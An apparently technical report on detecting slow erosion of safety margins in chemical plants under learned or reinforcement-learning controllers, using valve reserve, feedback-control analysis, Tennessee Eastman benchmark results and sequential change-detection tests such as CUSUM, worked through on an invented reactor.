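# Runtime monitoring for slow degradation of safety margins in AI-controlled industrial systems

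## Safety margins, learned controllers and plant alarms

An industrial plant's safety margin is the measured gap between its present state, or its remaining ability to respond, and the limit beyond which it is unsafe. Runtime monitoring checks, while the plant runs, whether that margin is still as large as it was when engineers last judged it acceptable.

A chemical reactor that runs at 180 °C and shuts down automatically at 200 °C has a temperature margin of 20 °C. If the valve that feeds cooling water to its jacket normally stands 70% open, the remaining 30% is also a margin, which the plant can use on a hot day or when the reaction speeds up. The valve margin can shrink while the temperature margin stays the same. When deposits build up on the cooling surface, the controller opens the valve further to keep the reactor at 180 °C. Someone watching only the temperature would see nothing wrong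 until the valve was fully open and no more cooling could be added.

### The layers of a plant

The controller acts first. It reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target (the setpoint) and moves a valve, typically about once a second. Most plant controllers use PID control, a formula that computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

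The alarm comes next. It is a message, usually with a sound, that alerts the control room when a reading crosses a limit engineers chose in advance. An alarm doesn't adjust any equipment, so the operator has to work out what is wrong and then change a setpoint, take the valve into manual control or call maintenance.

The automatic interlock is the last of these layers. When a reading passes the trip limit, the interlock shuts off the feed or forces the plant into some other safe condition, whatever the controller and the operator are doing. In good practice, the interlock has its own sensors and logic, so that a fault in the controller cannot disable it.

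Slow losses of safety margin can do harm even when an interlock is in place. A reactor with almost no spare cooling will still trip at 200 °C, but it will reach that temperature more often, and each trip is another chance for the last layer of protection to fail. Some interlocks work by opening the cooling valve fully, so they depend on the same fouled surface as the controller.

### Where learned controllers now run

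A learned controller is one whose policy or process model engineers fitted to data. One kind is the reinforcement-learning agent, a program that tries out actions, usually on a simulator, and increasingly chooses those that score higher. Another is model predictive control with a neural network. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to compare possible sequences of valve moves, carries out the first move of the best sequence, and repeats the calculation. Ngowi and Jäschke, in *Learning-based Health Aware Model Predictive Control*, describe such a controller for a gas-lift oil well. Their network estimates the value of the control objective over all later steps, so the controller has to optimise only one step at a time.

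According to Yokogawa (2023), the Japanese control-system maker that supplied the agent, a chemical plant of ENEOS Materials was the first in the world to formally adopt reinforcement learning for direct control. In early 2022 the agent ran a distillation column there for 35 days, working valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand. Staff modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and the trial then continued with the same control model. It lasted almost a year in all, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and the agent used 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa counts the model's continued use as robustness, which is fair as far as control performance goes, but after the shutdown the agent was running a plant somewhat different from the one its designers had prepared it for.

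Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a more ambitious case, with several coordinated agents directly controlling acid gas removal, the unit that washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas with an amine solution. Yokogawa (2025) trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to its CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, more explicitly describes the safety and interlock functions as fully intact. Yokogawa's early figures show 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions, but a detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them. Fewer interventions are a benefit, though operators who seldom adjust a valve also have fewer chances to notice that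 it is further open than it was a month ago.

These agents are becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's machine-written French summary, *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), describes the AI control function as a block inside the plant's existing controller, which the operator follows on the usual screen like a PID loop.

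Evonik, a German chemicals company, has so far left operators to decide whether to act on its models' recommendations. It simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results, which its sites at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium now use. A dashboard shows operators the recommended operating point. In the first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by about 6%. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that the company is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. A separate pilot in Singapore, which Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced in April, is also "open-loop", meaning that the software informs operators and engineers but does not adjust the plant itself.

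If operators routinely accept the recommendations of a system that only advises, the plant ends up in much the same state as it would under automatic control. Its safety margins therefore need the same monitoring, even though the system is not strictly a controller.

### How a margin erodes

The most familiar cause is physical. Zagorowska, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of models of degradation for control applications*, take their definition of degradation from a British standard: a "detrimental change in physical condition, with time, use, or external cause". Fouling, the build-up of deposits on a surface, is one example, and wear in valves and compressors is another. The survey lists three simple shapes for degradation d as a function of time t:

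- linear, d(t) = d_i + Ct, which adds the same amount every hour;
- concave, d(t) = d_f(1 − exp(−Ct)), which is fast at first and then levels off;
- convex, d(t) = d_i exp(Ct), which starts slowly and accelerates.

Here d_i is the initial degradation, d_f is the level at which it flattens out, and C is a constant that sets the speed of degradation. The convex shape is the most difficult for a monitor to handle because much of the loss comes late, when there may be no time to arrange a repair.

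Some degradation never appears in process data. Fouling in a heat exchanger shifts its exit temperature, but a crack growing towards a leak, an example from Zagorowska and colleagues, changes nothing that the control system ordinarily measures. Statistical tests on plant readings therefore cannot detect the crack, and finding it takes specialist equipment.

The way a plant runs also affects how fast it degrades, so a controller can speed up the loss of its own margin, and it usually doesn't account for this. For example, a controller that predicts only a few hours ahead can't account for fouling that builds up over six weeks. Ngowi and Jäschke point out that degradation is so slow that a controller has to predict very far ahead to include it, which makes the optimisation at each step very large. Their controller weighs erosion of the well's choke valve against oil production, and it performed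 well from some starting levels of erosion.

Sensor drift, by contrast, can reduce the real margin without changing the displayed one. Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor gradually comes to read 3 degrees low. The controller keeps the reading at 180 °C, so the reactor is actually at 183 °C and the 20-degree margin has shrunk to 17. Detecting this requires comparing the reading with an independent measurement, such as one from a second sensor.

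A process model can also stop fitting the plant. Catalysts age, suppliers change the feed, and maintenance crews replace pumps with slightly different ones. If opening a valve by one point removes less heat than it did last year and the model hasn't been updated, the controller will respond too weakly to a disturbance. The average temperature may stay on target while the peaks gradually rise toward the trip limit.

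The optimiser, which may be part of the controller or sit above it and choose its setpoints, can also reduce safety margins, because unused margin usually costs money. Evonik explains that operators often run separation plants with a margin to be sure of meeting the product specification, that this uses extra energy, and that its models help find the point where quality and energy use balance. Trimming that quality margin may be sensible, but an optimiser can trim a safety margin for the same reason unless someone has written the margin in as a constraint. Even then, the optimiser will tend to run the plant right up to the constraint, so if the constraint is set too close to the true safety limit, the real margin shrinks by the size of the error.

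Repeated controller updates can also reduce the safety margin, even when the equipment itself hasn't changed. Engineers normally compare a new version with the one it replaces and accept it if the difference is small. If each version uses one percentage point more of the valve's travel than the previous one, every update looks harmless, but after ten updates the plant has lost ten points of margin. Comparing each new version with the original would reveal the total loss.

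### An invented plant, and why its fixed alarm is late

All calculations from here on use the same hypothetical plant, which is the reactor described above under a learned controller. Fouling begins at hour 0 and follows the linear path.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Signal | unused travel of the cooling valve, one reading an hour |
| Mean when clean | 30% |
| Standard deviation | 2 percentage points |
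| Correlation between one reading and the next | 0.9 |
| Loss through fouling | 0.02 points an hour |
| Unsafe limit | 10% |
| Mean reaches the unsafe limit | about hour 1,000 |
| Time needed to arrange cleaning | 336 hours (two weeks) |
| Latest useful alarm | about hour 664 |

The mean can fall by 20 points, which at 0.02 points an hour takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Cleaning takes two weeks, so an alarm has to come within the first 664 hours to leave enough time for it. A later alarm may still let the operator reduce production or shut down the reactor in an orderly way, but cleaning would not restore the margin in time. Fouling removes only about half a point a day, and ordinary scatter is 2 points, so nobody would see a difference between today's trend and yesterday's.

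The temperature alarm does not help here because the controller holds the temperature at 180 °C throughout. An alarm on the valve could help, but engineers tend to set alarm limits close to the dangerous value, leaving an operator only enough time for a quick correction. Suppose the limit is 12%. The mean reaches it at hour 900, but because the readings scatter, the first single reading below 12% typically comes at around hour 730. That is still too late, because cleaning ordered then would start at about hour 1,066.

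Raising the limit to 24%, three standard deviations below the clean mean, would typically make the alarm sound within the first week of fouling. It would also cause false alarms, that is, alarms when nothing has changed, because a clean reactor's reading would fall below 24% by chance about once every two months. That rate is tolerable for one signal, but a plant with 300 such signals would have about five false alarms a day. People who face that many start to ignore or silence them, which is one form of alarm suppression.

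A limit of 20% looks better than either. The first reading below it would typically come at around hour 330, and chance alone would almost never produce one. On paper, then, a well-placed fixed limit works in this plant, because the clean valve has a single steady mean. Most real cooling valves do not have one. They open further on warm days and at high throughput, perhaps by ten points, and a fixed limit has to be set below the readings this produces to avoid false alarms every summer. That moves the limit back towards the danger. A fixed limit also ignores all earlier readings, while a sequential test updates its evidence with each one.

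Two numbers describe how well such an alarm performs. The false-alarm interval, written ARL0 (for "average run length"), is the average number of readings until an alarm when nothing has changed. For the 24% limit, it is roughly 1,500 readings. The detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm, and in the invented plant it must stay below 664 hours. Moving a fixed limit away from the normal mean lengthens both.

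Both numbers also depend on autocorrelation, the dependence of a reading on the readings shortly before it. If a warm afternoon opens the valve further at two o'clock, it will probably still be further open at three, so the second reading adds little new information. If hourly readings were independent, averaging a day's 24 of them would cut the standard deviation from 2 points to 0.4. If the correlation is 0.9 between consecutive hours and falls by the same factor with each additional hour, the daily average still has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Software designed for independent readings would therefore treat an ordinary 1.4-point deviation in the daily average as three and a half standard deviations.

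## Choosing a signal that still shows the loss under feedback control

A statistical test cannot find a change that the controller has already removed from the signal. A controller holds the controlled variable at its setpoint by adjusting the control input. In the invented plant, the controlled variable is the reactor temperature and the control input is the position of the cooling valve. A short derivation shows why fouling appears in the valve position but hardly at all in the temperature.

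### Where a disturbance ends up

Let y_t be the temperature's deviation from the setpoint at step t, u_t the valve's opening beyond its usual position, and d_t the deviation that a disturbance would cause if the valve stayed still. If each point of opening lowers the temperature by g degrees, then

y_t = d_t − g·u_{t−1}.

Integral control, the part of the PID formula that works on accumulated error, moves the valve at every step in proportion to the present error:

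u_t = u_{t−1} + K·y_t.

Putting the two together gives

y_{t+1} = (1 − gK)·y_t + (d_{t+1} − d_t).

Only the change in the disturbance from one step to the next affects the temperature. Suppose the cooling water suddenly becomes warmer, so that d jumps by D and stays there. The temperature error jumps to D and is then multiplied by 1 − gK at each step, so it shrinks to zero for any gK between 0 and 2. The valve settles D/g points further open for as long as the water stays warm.

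Suppose a step lasts six minutes, g is 0.5 °C per point and gK is 0.5. A 1 °C disturbance then causes a 1 °C error, which halves every six minutes and falls to 0.001 °C after an hour. The valve stays 2 points further open. A real reactor responds with a lag, which changes the shape of the transient but not the final state, because in a stable loop with integral action the valve settles only when the average error is zero.

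Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, call the pattern a fault leaves in the controlled output the fault signature. They write the output as e_k = a_k + μ·f_k, where a_k is independent noise, μ is the size of the original fault and f_k is the signature. In the loop above, f_k is (1 − gK)^k. The squares of these values measure how much evidence each reading can contribute, and with gK at 0.5 they add up to only 1.33. However long a monitor runs, it gets about as much evidence from this output as from one and a third readings of the full shift.

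Their simulations show that a fading fault signature delays detection even when it doesn't disappear completely. They used a CUSUM, a test that adds up successive deviations, with a false-alarm interval of about 870 readings. The test took 128 readings on average to raise an alarm when a fault of one standard deviation shrank to a quarter of its size in the output, compared with about 8 when a fault of the same initial size grew by a quarter.

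### Ramps and learned controllers

Fouling builds up at a steady rate, so d grows by a constant amount c at every step. The equation then gives a lasting temperature error of c/(gK), while the valve keeps opening by c/g per step. In the invented plant, the loss of 0.02 points an hour corresponds to 0.01 °C an hour, or 0.001 °C per step. The temperature settles 0.002 °C above its setpoint and stays there for 1,000 hours while the valve opens by another 20 points.

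In *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) studied step and ramp disturbances under several variants of PID control and described the signatures each leaves in the controlled variable and the control input. They suggest charting the two variables separately, which may make it easier to distinguish the disturbance's effect from the controller's response.

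With a learned controller, engineers usually have no such formula. A neural-network policy need not contain an integrator, so it may leave a lasting temperature error that varies with the operating point, and retraining can abruptly change how the fault shows up in the measurements. Engineers can simulate the fault and record how every variable responds, but the results apply only to the version of the controller they tested and are only as accurate as the simulator.

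The valve's final position is a safer signal. At a given load, water temperature and degree of fouling, the reactor normally needs one particular valve opening to stay at 180 °C, so any controller that holds 180 °C has to arrive at that opening, whatever its policy. This argument fails if the controller has another way to cool the reactor, such as cutting the feed or requesting colder water. It may then spread the loss over several actuators, and a monitor would have to track the reserve of each one.

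### The candidate signals

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a constraint | how close the plant is to a limit now | any loss the controller still compensates | a correct limit and an accurate sensor |
| Actuator reserve | how much compensation is left | losses that use no valve travel, or that fall on other actuators | true valve position and load data |
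| Interventions by a safety filter or interlock | how often the controller gets close to an unsafe action | slow losses before interventions become frequent | enough events to count |
| Prediction error of the controller's model | a difference between plant and model | whether the difference matters for safety | a model that stays fixed |
| Harris index | sluggish or oscillating control | a lasting shift in the control input | a single loop and its dead time |
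| Robustness value | distance from breaking a written requirement | whatever the requirement leaves out | a formal requirement with comparable units |
| Predicted probability of a violation | trouble ahead and the time left | changes that break the trend | a forecasting model and calibration data |

A safety filter is software that checks each action of the controller and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Each intervention is a kind of near miss and so seems worth counting, but interventions are rare in a healthy plant, and interlock trips are even rarer. Suppose the filter in the invented plant intervenes once every 200 hours when the reactor is clean. Over the 664 hours available for a useful alarm, that makes about 3.3 interventions, and a doubled rate would make 6.6. A clean reactor would produce seven or more about one time in twenty by chance, so even a doubling would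 be hard to establish in time.

The Harris index measures how well a loop suppresses random variation. A valve move affects the temperature only after a delay, called the dead time, and no controller can remove the variation that arises during that delay. The index divides this unavoidable variance by the observed variance, so the best possible score is 1. In the simple loop above, with a dead time of one step and a disturbance that wanders at random, the index is 1 − (1 − gK)², or 0.75. A steady ramp shifts the average error slightly but doesn't change the variance, so the index stays at 0.75 while the reserve runs out. If fouling also made each point of valve travel 20% less effective, the index would fall to 0.64. An engineer could tell from this that the loop had become more sluggish, but not how much valve travel remained.

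According to Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, the index also applies only to systems with one input, one output, no constraints and unchanging behaviour. Many learned controllers fall outside these limits because they manage several valves under constraints. Mallick and colleagues instead combined several features, such as costs and constraint margins, into one statistical distance from a baseline, and tested this on a simulated district heating network.

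The robustness value comes from signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on how signals behave over time. It is positive when the plant meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and its size measures by how much. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The robustness value is the smallest distance to either limit at any of those steps.

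For the invented plant, suppose the requirement is that the temperature stays below 200 °C and the valve reserve stays above 10%. Dividing each distance from its limit by its clean value of 20 puts the two on a common scale, so the robustness value starts at 1. By hour 500 the average reserve has dropped to 20% and the robustness value to 0.5. If the engineer had specified only the temperature limit, the value would still be 1. The logic adds precision and a way to combine several limits, but the engineer still has to know to include the valve. The same is true of the value of a barrier certificate, which a later section covers.

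Forecasts also estimate how much time remains before a violation. The method in *Predicting Nonfunctional Requirement Violations in Autonomous Systems* (Fang, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) first derives a formula that links each requirement to measurable parameters. While the system runs, the method fits a straight line to each parameter's recent values, calculates when the formula will cross its bound, and calls for action if that time is near enough. Applied to the invented plant with the true trend, it would predict a violation at hour 1,000 and, if cleaning needs two weeks' notice, call for action at hour 664. The forecast is sensitive to the estimated slope. At hour 300, a slope of 0.015 points an hour instead of 0.02 would move the predicted violation to about hour 1,230, and a slope of 0.025 would move it to hour 860.

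Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction to give their forecasts of the robustness value a statistical guarantee. The method widens its prediction intervals after misses and narrows them after successes, and it requires no assumptions about the data. The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over a long run. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a target miss rate of 10%, their bound allows an actual rate of anywhere from about 1% to 19% over 1,000 readings. They tested the method on racing cars, which produce 1,000 readings quickly. In the invented plant, 1,000 hourly readings take as long as the reactor takes to go from clean to the unsafe limit.

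### Why prediction error and safety can part ways

The prediction error of the controller's own model may seem the natural signal for a learned controller, and recording it takes almost no effort. In *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing*, Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring how well the model fits, because small deviations usually reduce the performance of model predictive control only slightly, but large ones can damage the plant. Their monitor for a laboratory water-treatment plant compares the rates at which tank levels rise or fall against reference slopes and classifies the result as normal, warning or error.

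The model's prediction error can grow without any loss of safety. Suppose the reactor's model last adjusted itself at hour 900, when fouling had used up 18 points of valve travel, and a crew then cleans the cooling surface. The model's first forecasts afterwards would be about 9 °C too high, a very large error, even though the margin is back to its best. Mallick and colleagues note that predictions can degrade without control getting worse. Lin and colleagues found that data can also become unfamiliar without a loss of robustness. When they changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in their simulation, many settings produced movements very unlike those in the training environment, but the robustness value stayed high because even a small neural network could handle the new conditions.

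The safety margin can also disappear while the prediction error stays small. Many controllers correct their model with the latest measurements before each forecast, so an hourly forecast is off only by the effect of the past hour's fouling, which is 0.01 °C. That error is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise, but a thousand hours of such fouling use up the entire margin. Fang and colleagues warn more generally that large changes in some parameters may be harmless while small changes in others cause serious disruption.

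The model has to stay fixed for its forecast error to show the loss. If engineers save a copy when the reactor is clean and never correct it, its forecast of the temperature from the valve position will be 5 °C off after 500 hours. That error gives much the same information as the valve reserve, but in less convenient units.

### Evidence from the Tennessee Eastman plant

Researchers most often study these questions on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper, and researchers can switch on numbered faults. In Fault 4, the closest to the invented plant, the reactor's cooling water suddenly arrives warmer and the controller compensates by using more of it.

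*The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed* gives an example of feedback control masking a fault. The simulated plant ran normally for 144 hours, then for 108 hours with fault 4 at about a third of full strength. One multivariate control chart tracked five controlled variables, including reactor temperature and pressure, and another tracked the five control inputs that regulate them. Only a few points on the chart of controlled variables crossed the limit, and an analyst might reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong. The chart of control inputs was clearly out of control, and the flow of cooling water had visibly risen. The control limits assumed independent readings, which the simulator does not produce, but the difference between the charts is far too large for that to explain.

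Two studies from November 2026 used the same public set of Tennessee Eastman runs. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct fault-free data and used its reconstruction error as the alarm signal. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a faulty stretch of data scores higher than a fault-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) estimated how strongly each actuator affects the sensors and looked for changes from a healthy reference. Its result is the number of evaluations in which the method named the right actuator at the end of the run.

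| Fault | Ammar Khodja and colleagues: area under the curve | Niggemann: right actuator named |
|---|---|---|
| 4, warmer cooling water to the reactor | 0.515 | not tested |
| 5, warmer cooling water to the condenser | 0.633 | not tested |
| 7, loss of pressure in a feed line | 0.695 | 248 of 249 |
| 13, slow drift in reaction kinetics | 0.918 | not tested |
| 14, sticking reactor cooling valve | 0.918 | 249 of 249 |

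The network did little better than guessing on fault 4, even though its inputs included the flow of cooling water. The likely reason is that Ammar Khodja and colleagues split the data into windows of 50 readings, or two and a half hours, and subtracted each window's mean from its readings. Once the transient is over, a lasting shift in the cooling flow is part of that mean, so the subtraction removes it. The other scores fit this explanation. Most step faults scored between 0.5 and 0.7, while most faults that keep the plant's readings changing, such as random variation and sticking, scored around 0.9.

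Niggemann kept the means from healthy operation fixed, specifically to preserve sustained compensation, and the method almost never missed fault 7. Two of the three rival methods used the same fixed means and got all 249 evaluations right, so the means seem to explain at least part of the result. However, the studies measure different things, and each of Niggemann's estimates drew on 19 hours of data, so they provide little evidence about early detection. Niggemann's method also raised a false alarm in 9 of 249 healthy evaluations.

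The score of 0.918 on the slow-drift fault is less encouraging for slow fouling than it looks. It isn't a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms. More importantly, each test run lasts 48 hours and the fault starts at hour 8, so the "slow" drift develops within 40 hours. In that time the invented plant loses 0.8 points of valve travel, less than half a standard deviation. Within a window of two and a half hours it loses 0.05 points, and subtracting the window's mean would remove nearly all the effect of earlier fouling.

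Other recent work has reduced the number of faults that researchers regard as undetectable. In *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025) detected faults 3 and 9 by tuning their charts on data from both faulty and normal runs. Both faults are disturbances in the temperature of a feed stream, and the neural network above scored 0.500 and 0.537 on them. A plant that has never fouled under its present controller has no such fault data, though a good simulator might supply some. Fault 4 is not inherently hard to detect either, since *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports detecting it at a tenth of its usual size.

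Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should react to fault 4. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats it as a disturbance that the cooling loop handles well without any change in the plant's dynamics, and uses it to check that a diagnostic method can tell such a disturbance from a structural fault. That test is sensible for fault diagnosis, but the extra cooling uses up part of the safety margin, and whether that loss matters depends on how much cooling is left.

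### Operating load

Changes in throughput can hide fouling or look like it. Suppose each extra percent of throughput uses half a point of valve travel. If the operators cut throughput by 5%, the reserve rises by 2.5 points, which is enough to hide 125 hours of fouling. If they raise throughput by 5%, the reserve falls by 2.5 points, as it would after 125 hours of fouling.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that a single boundary for normal behavior has to include every operating condition the plant has seen, so moderate faults fall inside it and gradual faults are detected late. They propose a separate boundary for each condition, but they have so far tested their network only under fixed conditions. Mallick and colleagues recommend including the plant's state and the disturbances acting on it among the monitored features, because the acceptable values of the other features depend on them.

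With a single valve, a simpler correction may be enough. The engineer fits the effect of throughput and cooling-water temperature on the clean valve, then converts every reading to a reference load. With the figures above, the corrected reserve is the measured reserve plus 0.5 times actual throughput minus reference throughput, in percent. If the reference is the heaviest load the plant must handle, the corrected reserve is what would remain in the worst case.

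The correction must use only quantities that fouling cannot change, such as feed rate and the temperature of the incoming water. The flow of cooling water and its temperature as it leaves the jacket both respond to fouling, so correcting for them would remove part of the loss from the signal.

### Sensor drift

A drifting sensor is worse than a changing load, because it misleads the controller and the monitor in the same way. When the reactor's temperature sensor comes to read 3 °C low, as in the earlier example, the controller of the simple loop also closes the valve by 6 points. The valve reserve therefore seems to improve while the real temperature margin shrinks, and those 6 points would cancel 300 hours of fouling on the monitor's chart. (In a reactor that releases much more heat as it warms up, the valve may have to open instead.)

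Comparing several measurements can expose such an error. In a test in *OperAItor* (2026), a reactor's pressure sensor suddenly became biased 15 minutes into the run. The monitor confirmed a fault within a minute, mainly because the pressure reading no longer agreed with the other measurements. As the controller acted on the false reading, a stronger disturbance of the process itself followed at about minute 47. The paper also reports that biased pressure readings were easy to confuse with a restricted vent, which has similar early symptoms. A drift over weeks would be harder to catch than a sudden bias, particularly if the monitor regularly relearned how the measurements normally relate.

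Forecasting does not help with this. Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that their monitor knows the system's state without error. The interlock's temperature sensor is an obvious choice for an independent measurement, but the two sensors may drift together if they are the same type and sit in the same pocket, so a sensor of another type is better. A heat balance over the cooling jacket, calculated from the water's flow and temperature rise, gives a rougher check that doesn't depend on either reactor sensor.

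The valve signal has a similar weakness, because the controller's output is only the commanded position, and a worn or sticking valve may not reach it. The monitor should therefore read the actual position from a sensor on the valve stem.

### Valve reserve in the invented plant

In the invented plant, the average valve reserve shows the loss most clearly while there is still time to act. By hour 500 it has fallen by 10 points, five times its standard deviation, while the temperature is 0.002 °C off its setpoint and the Harris index may not have changed at all. The plant's unsafe limit is also defined in terms of the reserve, so an engineer can convert a trend directly into the hours left for cleaning. Monitoring the reserve requires no model of the learned controller, and readings remain comparable across controller versions as long as each version cools the reactor with the same valve.

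It also responds to anything else that uses up cooling, such as warm water or an aggressive optimiser. It therefore does little to identify the cause of a loss, but the operator needs to know about the loss whatever the cause, and can investigate afterwards.

The calculations below therefore use the hourly valve reserve, read at the valve stem and converted to a constant reference load, with the clean mean of 30% and standard deviation of 2 points given earlier. They assume that the controller's temperature sensor is accurate, which a monitor in a real plant would have to check separately.

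## Choosing a sequential test for a slow change

A sequential test turns the hourly readings of valve reserve into a running score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. This section treats the readings as independent because nearly all the theory begins with that assumption and it makes the tests easier to compare. The readings in the invented plant are strongly autocorrelated, which the next section deals with.

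A standard scale keeps the formulas short. Let

x_t = (30 − reserve at hour t) / 2.

When the reactor is clean, x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it rises as the reserve falls. Fouling lowers the reserve by 0.02 points an hour, so the mean of x rises by β = 0.01 per reading.

### Five tests on the same readings

The simplest rule, a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading exceeds a limit. The 24% limit from the first section corresponds to x = 3, and its false-alarm interval is 741 hours if the readings are independent.

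The CUSUM adds up what each reading exceeds an allowance k by, and never falls below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm at S_t ≥ h.

The allowance k comes from a likelihood ratio, the probability of a reading if the mean has shifted by δ divided by its probability if nothing has changed. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of this ratio is δ(x_t − δ/2). Adding up the logarithms and dividing by δ gives the CUSUM with k = δ/2, so k = 0.25 suits a shift of half a standard deviation, or one point of valve travel. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include CUSUM among eight detectors of faults in a reinforcement-learning agent's runs, and expect it to work better on sustained shifts than on isolated anomalies.

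The EWMA averages all the readings so far but gives older ones less weight:

Z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)Z_{t−1}, with an alarm at Z_t ≥ L·√(λ/(2 − λ)).

The square root is the standard deviation of Z once the test has run for a while. *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues, 2026) also gives a version with narrower limits for the first few readings.

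The Shiryaev–Roberts test uses the same likelihood ratio as the CUSUM. The CUSUM keeps only the most likely starting time of the change, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})·exp(δx_t − δ²/2).

Its threshold is easy to choose. As long as nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per reading. The average value of R when the test stops therefore equals the average number of readings taken. R has reached the threshold by then, so a threshold of 740 guarantees an average of at least 740 readings before a false alarm. E-processes, which a later section applies to safety certificates, rest on a similar argument.

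The GLR test needs no δ. It tries every starting time j and, for each, the size of shift that fits the later readings best. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the result for a normal mean, which here counts only positive sums:

G_t = max over j < t of (x_{j+1} + … + x_t)² / (2(t − j)).

*Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) also points out that the test requires no lower bound on the size of the change.

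Suppose hourly readings of the reserve are, in order, 29, 27, 28, 30 and 26%. The scores below use k = 0.25, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (single reading) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| CUSUM | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 8 |
| EWMA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 1.13 | 3.99 | 7.25 | 7.28 | 19.87 | 740 |
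| GLR | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.56 | 1.13 | 2.53 | 6.75 |

At hour 5, the GLR score comes from the last four readings, which average 1.1. The thresholds give false-alarm intervals of roughly 740 to 1,000 hours. Shiryaev–Roberts has the longest interval because its score usually overshoots the threshold. The EWMA threshold corresponds to L = 2.7. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives an interval of 369 readings for a two-sided chart with that L, and a one-sided chart has about twice that interval. The GLR threshold is the one Han and Tsung used, converted to this scale.

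### What theory proves about a sudden change

In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a test by its worst average detection delay over every possible time of the change and every possible run of readings before it. The best test has the shortest worst-case delay among all tests with at least a given false-alarm interval. Lorden proved that the CUSUM approaches this optimum as the false-alarm interval grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any interval. The CUSUM's worst case is a change that arrives when its score is at zero, where the score also starts.

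Other tests are best by other measures. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that the Shewhart chart has the highest probability of catching a change on the reading at which it happens. Moshe Pollak's measure averages over the earlier readings instead of assuming the worst, as Lorden's does, and by that measure Shiryaev–Roberts stays within a constant number of readings of the optimum. The EWMA has no comparable result. Srivastava and Wu, in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, found it less efficient than the other two for a sudden shift when false alarms are rare.

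The CUSUM theorem assumes that the readings are independent, that the engineer knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the distribution stays the same once it has changed. Fouling violates the last assumption. An hour after it begins, the readings are practically indistinguishable from clean ones, and later the mean passes every value of δ that an engineer might have chosen. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 is optimal for a shift of 0.5, but the ramp is that size only around hour 50. The CUSUM may still detect the ramp quickly, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

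Some losses of margin do fit the theorem. If a new version of the controller uses one more point of valve travel from its first hour, the mean of x jumps by 0.5 and stays there, and k = 0.25 is the right allowance for exactly that change.

### The CUSUM on the invented plant

A rough delay for the ramp follows from ignoring the scatter. With x_t = βt, the score stays at zero until βt exceeds k, which happens at t = k/β. From then on each reading adds a little more than the one before, and s hours later the score is about βs²/2. It reaches h when s = √(2h/β). So

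delay ≈ k/β + √(2h/β).

With k = 0.25, h = 8 and β = 0.01, the score stays at zero for 25 hours and then climbs for 40 hours, for a total of 65 hours.

David Siegmund's approximation gives the false-alarm interval:

ARL0 ≈ (e^{2kb} − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

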